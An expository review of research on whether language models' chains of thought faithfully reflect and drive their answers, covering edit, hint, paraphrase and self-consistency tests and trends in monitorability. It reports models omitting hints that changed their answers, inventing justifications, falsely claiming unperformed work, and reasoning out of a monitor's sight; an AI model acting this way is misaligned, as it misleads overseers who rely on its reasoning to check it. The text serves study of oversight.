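The best behavioural evidence comes from tasks that a model fails when it has to answer immediately but solves when it can write first. If writing an equally long string of dots does not help, the model needs something from the text itself. On such a task, the model cannot have worked out the whole answer in advance and then written an unrelated justification. One reason to expect such tasks to exist is that models have a limited number of layers, as Korbak and colleagues pointed out.

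This argument gives a minimum for how often the text matters. Let p₀ be the model's accuracy without writing and p₁ its accuracy with writing. Even if the model could solve every question in the first group again after writing, at least p₁ − p₀ of all questions would come out right only with the text. As a share of the questions it gets right with writing, that is

share that needed the text ≥ (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

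On AQuA, the accuracies of 28% and 43% give a minimum share of about 35%. The true share may be higher because some of the correct immediate answers were probably lucky guesses, which are right 20% of the time with five options. On ARC Easy, accuracy was 96% either way, so the minimum is zero and we can't conclude anything from it.

The calculation requires no assumptions about the model's internals and no planted errors in the text. If a model cannot succeed without its written reasoning, a monitor that reads this reasoning has access to something the model depends on. But the calculation does not show that every written step mattered, or that the model used the steps as a reader would.

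If this is right, a model should rely more on its written reasoning when a task is hard for it. Lanham and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, writing out reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without written reasoning, and models of any given size were more likely to do so when the sums were easier.

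### How reliance changes with difficulty

Jia and Mu (September 2026) looked at difficulty in much more detail in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They mainly tested Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT on school maths problems from GSM8K, exam questions in many subjects from MMLU, and difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least three written steps, which left 7,691 chains of reasoning.

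Jia and Mu altered one step in each reasoning chain, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Some edits changed a number or an operation, while others introduced a false claim, such as one ruling out the correct option. Jia and Mu then sorted 21,238 continuations by how the model responded to the mistake. In error propagation, the model followed the mistake to a wrong answer. In self-correction, it pointed out the mistake and recovered. In silent bypass, it reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

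| Questions | Accuracy before the edit | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Errors spread more often on the sets that were harder for the model. However, the edits to GSM8K changed only numbers and operations, while the edits to the other two sets introduced false claims. Jia and Mu therefore tested both kinds of edit on GSM8K and on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows how often errors spread.

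| Edit | GSM8K | Harder arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers or operations | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claims | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors from both kinds of edit propagated more on harder problems. In a regression on all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the regression explained, not 98.8% of all the variation. The table shows that the kind of edit can also matter a great deal when the edit changes the calculation itself. The clearest evidence that difficulty matters comes from MMLU, where every question had four options and received the same kinds of edit. Error propagation across its subjects ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

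Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, with error propagation of 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. A small DeepSeek model trained for step-by-step reasoning followed the pattern less closely. Its rates were 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%, even though it was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks. Jia and Mu think its training may have taught it to check its work.

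A judge model did much of the sorting. Among the continuations that did not propagate the error, the share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. The wording did not affect the rate of error propagation. But when two people labelled a random sample, they found error propagation in only 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the study's labels. They found it in 15% of the MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases. The human labels show the same trend as the main results, but it is weaker.

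These results support the claim that the text can determine the answer on hard tasks, but they are weaker evidence that it has no effect on easy ones. When Gemma continued from a wrong step in a school maths problem, it could still use the question and any correct steps before the error. It may have processed the wrong step, worked out the right value and continued without mentioning the error. Bao and colleagues had found that corrupting digits in GPT-3.5-turbo's working ruined its accuracy on the same problem set. The two studies tested different models, but Jia and Mu also changed only one step and let the model keep writing, which gave it a chance to recover.

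Jia and Mu also recorded Gemma's activations before, at and after the edit in all 42 layers. They used them to train probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label from activations. The best probe for error propagation was right 86.2% of the time. The best probe for silent bypass was right 79.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than always choosing the more common label.

A probe's accuracy depends on its labels, though. Jia and Mu first labelled the continuations with a simple keyword rule, and a three-way probe reached 99.9% accuracy. When they used the judge model's labels instead, the same kind of probe on the same activations reached 75.0%. The keyword labels partly reflected which edit they had made, which the probe could easily detect. On 198 continuations labelled by a person, the bypass probe scored 66.7%, while always answering "bypass" would have scored 60.6%.

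Jia and Mu then tried to change Gemma's behaviour by adding to its activations a direction that a probe had found. A single direction had no reliable effect in 11,556 generated texts. A stronger method with eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases of error propagation. The probes could partly predict Gemma's behaviour, but neither method controlled it reliably. Jia and Mu also say that their results concern how the text affects the answer, and leave open whether the text describes the computation that produced the answer.

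### Why the argument weakens as models improve

A model could need its chain of thought and still write it in a way that conceals what it is doing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported how well 13 reasoning models could control this text when instructed to. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks combined a problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The models followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. They often continued to break the instruction after writing that they were doing so.

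The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, found that models follow instructions better in their final answers than in their chains of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time when asked to do things like reason about genetics without writing "chromosome".

If a model could compose its chain of thought as freely as an essay, it should have little trouble writing it in lowercase, so the failures are some evidence that the text is tied to solving the problem. Another possible explanation is that training may have given models little practice at following instructions about their reasoning. OpenAI does not know why control is so low, and it notes that following a user's formatting instructions is only a stand-in for hiding a harmful plan. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

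In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined control together with how well models reason without writing. One thing that improved reasoning without a chain was lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after its first stage of training on text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens it is

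exp( −(1/n) × Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ),

so a perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Some changes to model architecture also improved reasoning without a chain. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

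A plausible reason for the link with perplexity is that people often write down a result without the working behind it, so a model has to find the result in a single pass to predict such text well. In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also collected evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning.

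As models get better at answering without written reasoning, the first premise of the necessity argument holds for fewer tasks, because there are fewer that a model cannot solve immediately. If a model's accuracy is 10% without writing and 90% with it, at least 89% of its correct answers needed the text. If a newer model scores 70% and 95%, that minimum falls to 26%. The newer model might still use its text just as much, but the comparison can no longer show that it does. Testers can move to harder tasks, where writing still makes a large difference, but the results will be weaker evidence about the easier work that people give these models every day.

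Changes in architecture can also weaken the argument from the number of layers. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can take more successive steps without writing them out. draganover cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has this design. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned against a race towards models that can't be monitored. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, also found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

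The OpenAI studies differ on reinforcement learning. In March, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on maths problems reduced one small open model's control score by more than a factor of ten. In November, it listed reinforcement learning among the things that can increase control. Both can be true if the effect depends on the model and on what the training rewards. Low control in one generation of models is therefore a poor guide to control in the next.

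### Models repair edits

Reasoning models often recover from edits that a tester might expect to cause a wrong answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to the chains of thought of nine open-weight models. Five kinds inserted random characters, text from Wikipedia, false mathematical facts, wrong steps or the openings of unrelated chains. The other two, rewording the chain so far and having another model write one step, were meant to be harmless. They made each edit at five points in the chain and sampled eight continuations each time, producing nearly three million chains.

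The models usually still reached the right answer, with near-perfect scores in most conditions. Larger models recovered more often, and early edits did more harm than late ones. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved before the edits, so the results may not hold for problems near the limit of a model's ability.

Irrelevant or misleading text could make these models' chains more than three times as long, as the models expressed doubt and recovered. The edits affected the models even when the answer stayed the same, so a tester who recorded only the answers might wrongly conclude that the models ignore their chains. Testers should therefore record what a model writes after an edit as well as its final answer, though this would still miss a model that corrected a mistake without mentioning it.

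Rewording had a different effect, making the chains shorter but reducing accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues found that rewording tended to remove phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which help models catch errors. This is a simpler explanation for the lost accuracy than a hidden code in the original wording, which the logic of the paraphrase test might suggest.

### Edited text may be unlike what the model writes

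A model's response to an edit can also reflect how it handles unfamiliar text rather than how it uses its own reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that rows of dots may have lowered accuracy on some tasks because the model had not seen such text in training. Jia and Mu acknowledge that they inserted some false claims that no model would write spontaneously.

They give two reasons to take their results seriously anyway. First, when an error spread, the continuation was more likely to reuse words from the inserted text, so the model was not just confused and failing at random. Second, models do sometimes have to continue from text they did not write, such as when a tool returns a wrong result or an attacker hides a false claim in a document. An edited chain is a realistic test of what a model will do in those cases, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model used its own correct steps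 on an ordinary run.

One solution is to use only text that the model wrote itself. Zaman and Srivastava do this with swapped chains, although a chain may not fit the question it is paired with. Early answering also uses the model's own words, but the model has to answer when it would have kept writing.

### Relying on text without using its meaning

A model can depend on its written reasoning without using it the way a reader would. For example, a model answering multiple-choice questions might mention an example from physics whenever it has already selected option B. Its final answer would then depend on whether that example is present, and not on the rest of the text. Removing the example would change the answer, so the model does rely on the text, but a reader who follows the written argument would learn nothing about how the model chose B.

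The paraphrase test catches only codes that depend on exact wording or punctuation. It would miss one carried by the physics example, because a reworded chain would still contain that example. Such a code can arise without anyone designing it, because training rewards a model for getting the answer right, however it uses the words in its reasoning.

In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank objected more generally that tests like these measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests compare some of a model's outputs with others, which can show whether the outputs are consistent but not whether the stated reasoning matches the process inside the model.

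The objection is strongest for explanations that a model writes after its answer. These had no part in producing the answer, so editing them can show at most whether the model defends a consistent position. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so if changing it changes the answer, the tester has learned about cause and effect inside the system as well as consistency. But this result only covers the step from the text to the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank are right that it doesn't show what produced the text.

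They proposed their own measure, CC-SHAP. According to Zaman and Srivastava, it compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer with how much that part contributed to the stated reasoning. A mismatch would be a reason for suspicion, but a match would not show that the model computed its answer the way it stated. For example, Machine B's stored answer and its printed steps both depend on the digits of 36 and 59, yet B never adds them in the way the steps describe.

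## What follows when a model leaves out something that changed its answer?

Text-editing tests change the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes, whereas hint tests start with a known influence on the answer and check whether the stated reasoning mentions it. In an example from Barez and colleagues, based on the triangle problem, the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may write its usual steps, copy 32 cm from that line as the perimeter, and never mention the line. A reader would see what looks like an addition mistake and would not learn that the number came from the prompt.

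### How a hint test works

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version they reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on a new question. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern, even in long justifications of wrong answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

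Those models are now of historical interest, but later studies kept the design. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied it to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. A test of this kind has five steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
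4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.
5. Correct for switches that would have happened without the hint.

Chen and colleagues used some neutral hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option, or invented metadata that contained the answer. They meant other hints to be more worrying. In one, they told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use the information.

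The fifth step matters because a model may change its answer on a second attempt even without a hint. Suppose a tester plants hints in 1,000 questions and the model switches to the hinted option in 300. When the tester repeats the questions without hints, the model switches to those same options in 40. The hints then account for about 260 of the 300 switches. If 78 chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the raw acknowledgement rate is 78/300 = 26% and the corrected rate is 78/260 = 30%. The corrected rate is higher because it excludes the estimated number of switches that happened by chance, in which the model had no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

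Testers can also run each question many times. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked a small DeepSeek model each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more common. This shows that the hint affected how often the model gave that answer, but it doesn't identify which runs the hint changed. If a hint raises an answer's frequency from 50% to 60%, perhaps only one in six of the runs that gave this answer did so because of the hint.

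### How often models mention the hint

Averaged over all types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Anthropic's summary of the work by Chen and colleagues. For the group that included the unauthorised-access hint, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Both are older models, from early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models leave hints out.

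Anthropic also tried to raise the rate by training an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, where it would have to rely on its written reasoning. The rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. They often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

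More recent open models seem to do better on some hints. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the rate ranged from 35.5% to 79.4% depending on the type of hint.

The result also depends on which text the tester reads. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added a misleading sentence to medical questions. The sentence either asserted a wrong answer or gave made-up clinical evidence for it. Two open models mentioned the sentence in 81% to 98% of their chains of thought. Those two models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mentioned it in 7% to 90% of their final responses, which are all that users of many commercial models can read.

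These rates cannot be compared with those of Chen and colleagues, because Linzmayer and Elhadad counted any mention of the sentence, whether or not the model had followed it. Their results show why a hint test keeps only the cases in which the answer changed. When GPT-5.4's response did not mention a bare assertion, the model had chosen the asserted answer 61% of the time. When the response did not mention made-up evidence, the figure was 2%, so the omission usually meant that the model had not followed the evidence.

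### A test that plants nothing

Hint tests use artificial hints, so they don't show whether models omit influences in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for omissions without adding anything to the prompt. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each in a separate conversation. A model that answers Yes to both, or No to both, has contradicted itself.

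For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked 200 times whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered No 198 times. In the run that Arcuschin and colleagues print, it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When the places were swapped, the correct answer was Yes, but the model answered No in 126 of 200 runs. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

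One contradiction could be an accident, so Arcuschin and colleagues set three conditions for calling a pair unfaithful:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions that make the same kind of comparison, the model's answers lean towards Yes or No by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it does worse on is one where the correct answer goes against that lean.

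The team tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, with 13.49% of pairs meeting all three conditions. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. When the team collected 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

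The lowest rates are hard to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs (roughly 97) are still ambiguous after filtering. DeepSeek-R1's rate corresponds to about 18 unfaithful pairs, so ambiguous wording could explain some or all of them. Claude's near-perfect score also came partly from declining to answer. With a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, it gave at least one non-committal response to 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly.

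A flagged pair shows that something besides the stated argument affected the answers, since applying the same argument to both questions would have given opposite answers. Arcuschin and colleagues think that the model leans towards Yes or No for a type of question and then finds reasons to match. They also consider that the wording may change which facts the model recalls. If a model recalls different release dates for a film depending on how the question is worded, each chain could be an accurate report of faulty recall. In the median model, 52% of flagged pairs involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument, so faulty recall could account for many of them. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but argued differently, which faulty recall can't explain.

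The same paper examines correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university maths competition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one set of values for n = 2, found they didn't work, and then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The text contains no such examination. The model therefore left out a step and also falsely claimed to have done it, unless it somehow did the work in its activations.

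### Is an omission a misdescription?

A hint test shows that the hint changed some answers and that the chain of thought did not acknowledge it. Two different computations could produce this result. A model might see that a professor favours C, look at C more closely, find a good argument for C, and answer C because of it. Its chain of thought would describe that argument accurately but leave out what prompted the closer look. Or the model might settle on C because of the professor and make up a fact to support it. A hint test gives both cases the same score, although the first account is incomplete and the second misdescribes how the model got its answer.

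Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests treat an omission, which may only be compression, as a false account. They tried to separate the two in a series of experiments.

The first experiments tested three small models, one from Google's Gemma family and two from Meta's Llama family, on three question sets. OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy contain science questions, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Later experiments added two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-3-32B, on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. The hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, placed in metadata, or given with black squares, which marked the correct options in worked examples and then the suggested option in the question.

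The table gives their results on the 500 OpenbookQA questions. Each cell shows how many chains left out the hint, out of those where the model switched to the hinted answer.

| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it | 233 of 292 | 484 of 488 | 27 of 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 54 of 54 | 36 of 36 | 39 of 39 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 175 of 179 | 368 of 368 | 45 of 45 |
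| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 120 of 174 | 471 of 488 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 55 of 84 | 147 of 156 | 65 of 65 |

Most of these chains are unfaithful at face value, but only 24 of the 175 silent chains from Llama-3-8B-Instruct under the professor hint contained usable text. Most of the rest were empty or consisted of end-of-text markers. An empty chain omits the hint but contains no false account.

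Zaman and Srivastava then ran two other tests on the chains that left out the hint. The first replaced the chain with three dots, and the second made the model unlearn individual steps. Under the professor hint on ARC-Easy, 45% of these chains from gemma passed the first test, and 34% of those eligible for the second passed it. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figures were 39% and 65%. On StrategyQA, gemma left out the hint in 83 chains, and none of them passed either test.

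These results suggest that a chain of thought can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint. This is consistent with the hint test, because an answer can depend on both the hint and the text. Replacing the text with dots may change the answer even if the text gives a misleading explanation of why the model switched answers.

### Would the model mention the hint if it tried again?

If a chain leaves out the hint only because it is a selective summary, another chain for the same question might include it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore sampled 128 responses to each question. Let n be the number that switched to the hinted answer and c the number of those that acknowledged the hint. Their measure is

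faithful@k = average over questions of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k chains drawn from the n all leave out the hint. The whole expression therefore gives the probability that at least one of them acknowledges it.

With the professor hint, gemma's score came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black squares hints, the small models' curves were almost flat. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also improved mainly with the professor hint, but Qwen-3-32B improved with all three hints. Zaman and Srivastava interpret a rising curve as a sign of incompleteness and a flat one as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

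A score of 0.9 sounds as if the model almost always acknowledges the hint, but it can come from a low rate. Suppose 40 responses to a question switch to the hinted answer and 4 of them acknowledge it. A reader who sees one chain has a 10% chance of learning about the hint. For 16 chains, the formula gives

1 − C(36, 16) / C(40, 16) ≈ 0.88.

The formula must rise with k whenever some chains acknowledge the hint and others don't, so the rise itself is not evidence of incomplete reporting either. Zaman and Srivastava say that a steady increase fits incomplete reporting and not faithfulness that occurs at random, but the curve would rise in much the same way if each chain had an independent 10% probability of acknowledging the hint.

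Scoring errors add to the problem. A judge model decided which chains acknowledged the hint. When the team checked 100 of these decisions by hand, they found that the judge had wrongly credited 11% of the chains that did not acknowledge it. If such errors were independent, a model that never acknowledged the hint would still score 1 − 0.89¹⁶ ≈ 0.85 at k = 16. The flat curves show that the judge's error rate was not this high for every hint. Errors are more likely with the professor hint, because a chain can mention the professor without saying that the suggestion affected the answer.

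The flat curves are therefore more informative. They show that for most questions, almost no chain acknowledged the hint, however many chains the model wrote. By Zaman and Srivastava's criterion, the small models' failure to mention the metadata and black-square hints looks like unfaithfulness rather than compression.

Anthropic's results also make it unlikely that models leave out hints for lack of space. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it. This may be partly because harder questions tend to need longer chains, and Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Still, a model that writes several paragraphs has room for one short sentence saying that a professor suggested C.

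### How a hint can work through text that never mentions it

Causal mediation analysis gives Zaman and Srivastava's objection better support. They used it to compare direct and indirect effects in cases where the chain of thought did not mention the hint.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The hint favours C, and each cell gives the probability that the model answers C.

| | Chain written without the hint | Chain written with the hint |
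|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Question with the hint | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Adding the hint but keeping the original chain raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving out the hint but using the chain written with the hint present raises it from 0.05 to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.40. Making both changes raises it to 0.85, a total effect of 0.80. The total is more than the 0.60 sum of the two separate effects because, in this example, the hint and the new chain reinforce each other.

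With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was usually larger, and with black squares, the indirect effect was usually larger. Qwen-3-32B was an exception because its indirect effect with the metadata hint was negative. The reasoning chains it wrote with that hint made the hinted answer less likely when they were added to the question without the hint.

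For each of their 40 questions, Macar and colleagues took one chain of thought in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the chain after each sentence, added the part before the cut to the question without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual. They call this "nudged reasoning". The hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, was 30% less common when the prompt contained a hint.

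So a chain can leave out the hint and still be part of how the hint changes the answer, which means that not all such chains are purely post-hoc accounts. But the indirect effect doesn't show that the chain describes the decision accurately. A model may write a false fact because of the hint and then rely on that fact when it answers. Some of Zaman and Srivastava's examples look like this. In one, the model treated an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear, which supported the hinted answer. In others, it stated false facts or skipped options it would otherwise have considered.

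### What people want from the text

Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases but explains it with textbook medical reasoning. A doctor can still use that explanation to check the diagnosis, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know whether the model will get an unusual case right.

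In the 2024 forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist argues that people have concluded too much from tests of this kind. Nobody expects a person to list every factor behind a decision, and the person cannot know some of them. Nostalgebraist also argues that reading the chain of thought has large advantages over other ways to study a model, because the text is in ordinary language and helps produce the answer, and recommends reading it in good faith while accepting that it omits things and sometimes misleads.

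This is a good argument against ignoring chains of thought, but it is weaker when the missing factor is the one the reader is looking for. Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates, using identical CVs under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. Ethnic and gender biases almost never appear in a chain of thought, but the names affected which considerations the model raised. The model might write that a candidate is overqualified, and that might have influenced the decision, but an employer checking the chain for discrimination would still be misled.

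Barez and colleagues also point out that in critical fields, people can check a person's explanation against documents and other direct evidence, which they often don't do for models. They add that training can lead models to pursue aims they don't state. They agree with Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount of it is still dangerous.

How much a reader can learn from silence depends on how often the model mentions an influence when there is one. Let s be the share of answers that an improper influence has changed, and m the rate at which the model mentions it. If the model never mentions an influence that isn't there, the probability that a silent chain hides one is

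s(1 − m) / [ s(1 − m) + (1 − s) ].

Suppose s is 20%. If the mention rate m is 25%, the average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a chain that doesn't mention the influence lowers the probability only to about 16%. If m is 90%, the probability falls to about 2%. The calculation is the same whether the omissions are due to compression or to something worse. If the reader can sample 16 chains instead of one, m becomes something like faithful@16, so Zaman and Srivastava's measure is more useful to a developer with access to the model than to someone who sees a single response.

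Chains can also help an observer detect an influence they don't acknowledge. Linzmayer and Elhadad used a weaker model as a monitor to look for answers that the misleading sentence had changed. When it read the chains of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it caught 78% of the changed answers and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones. When it read only the final responses, it caught 23%. These figures are probably optimistic, because Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the monitor's instructions after studying the same data. The monitor also did worse on text that did not mention the misleading sentence, for all the models and both sets of instructions.

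### Why passing a hint test shows less than failing one

If a hint repeatedly changes a model's answer and its chains of thought never acknowledge the hint, those chains are an incomplete account of what affected the answer. Finding out whether they are also false takes further work, such as checking the facts they give.

Acknowledging the hint does not similarly show that the rest of the text is accurate. Suppose machine B, which looks up 36 + 59 and then prints steps it never used, also had a rule to follow any answer suggested in the prompt and print a line saying so. It would pass every hint test of this kind, but its usual account of adding and carrying would still be false.

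In 2025, Turpin and colleagues trained models to say when they were exploiting a flaw in a task, and Arcuschin and colleagues report that this cut undetected cases from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava caution that the final tests closely resembled the training examples, so it is unclear whether the models would also mention other kinds of influence. They worry that training models to do well on hint tests will teach them to mention hints without making the rest of their reasoning more faithful.

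Testers can plant more kinds of hint, but finding that a model acknowledges one kind is weak evidence that it will acknowledge another. On OpenbookQA, gemma acknowledged the professor in 59 of the 292 cases where it followed that hint, but acknowledged the metadata in 4 of 488. The most important influences in practice may be ones that nobody has thought to plant, such as the tendency to favour Yes or No that Arcuschin and colleagues found. They conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

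## Can people tell from the text whether the reasoning is real?

In a hint test, the tester knows what influenced the answer, but someone reading a chain of thought in ordinary use has only the text. Readers can't always tell from the text whether the reasoning is real, because machines A and B print the same steps for 36 + 59. They could still judge correctly most of the time if post-hoc accounts usually looked different from faithful ones.

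### Guessing which sentence mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a narrower skill: whether readers can tell which earlier sentence a later one depends on. They used chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school maths problems from GSM8K. For each target sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the target again. Let q be the question, s₁, s₂, … the sentences, and M the sentence the model writes next. Sentence c influences target t if

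M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c) differs in meaning from M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁).

The models always picked their most probable token, so random sampling could not cause a difference. A judge model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the team used only clear cases. They checked 200 of the judge's ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered the same 50 questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which influenced the target. It also showed the beginning of the model's replacement sentence. In one question, the model had to find the total distance James runs each week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the replacement began with a remark about what to find first.

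| Option | Earlier sentence |
|---|---|
| A | An opening remark that James is doing sprints |
| B | A restatement of the numbers in the problem |
| C | A remark about breaking the problem down step by step |
| D | A remark about understanding the components first |

The right answer is C. Without option B, the model could still read the 60 metres in the question, although B looks more natural because it contains that number.

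Participants were right 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and their scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Levy and colleagues found no sign that a scientific background, experience with AI or more time per question helped. The most popular option was right 40% of the time, both across all 50 questions and on the 25 where at least half of the participants chose it. The paper's abstract gives 42% for those 25 questions, but 42% of 25 isn't a whole number, so 40% (10 questions) is probably correct.

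The average combines very different scores for the two models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's text but only 20.9%, worse than guessing, on Qwen3's. Participants reading Qwen3's text probably relied on a definite but mistaken idea of what mattered. However, the gap might change with a new set of questions. Each model supplied only about half of the questions, and the main statistical test accounted for differences between participants but not between questions.

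The answer key is also based on behaviour, since it records which deletions change the next sentence. Deleting a sentence the model used may change nothing if the model can find the same information elsewhere. In the sprint problem, for example, the model may have taken the 60 metres from sentence B on the ordinary run. The test also leaves out the sentence just before the target, because the model writes that sentence again when it is deleted. Readers therefore could not pick what is often the most obvious link.

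Some of the dependencies have little to do with the calculation. In a problem about buying 16 glasses, DeepSeek-R1 reached the correct total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants who agreed on an answer chose the sentence that works out the price of a discounted glass. The correct choice was the opening phrase, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went straight to stating the total. These readers misjudged what made the model stop to check, but they may have understood how it got $64.

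The experiment is good evidence that people can't predict how a model will react to a missing sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand its calculations. The models also solved all of these problems easily, and Jia and Mu found that models usually recover from an error planted in the working for a GSM8K problem. Readers might do better or worse on problems where the answer depends more on the text.

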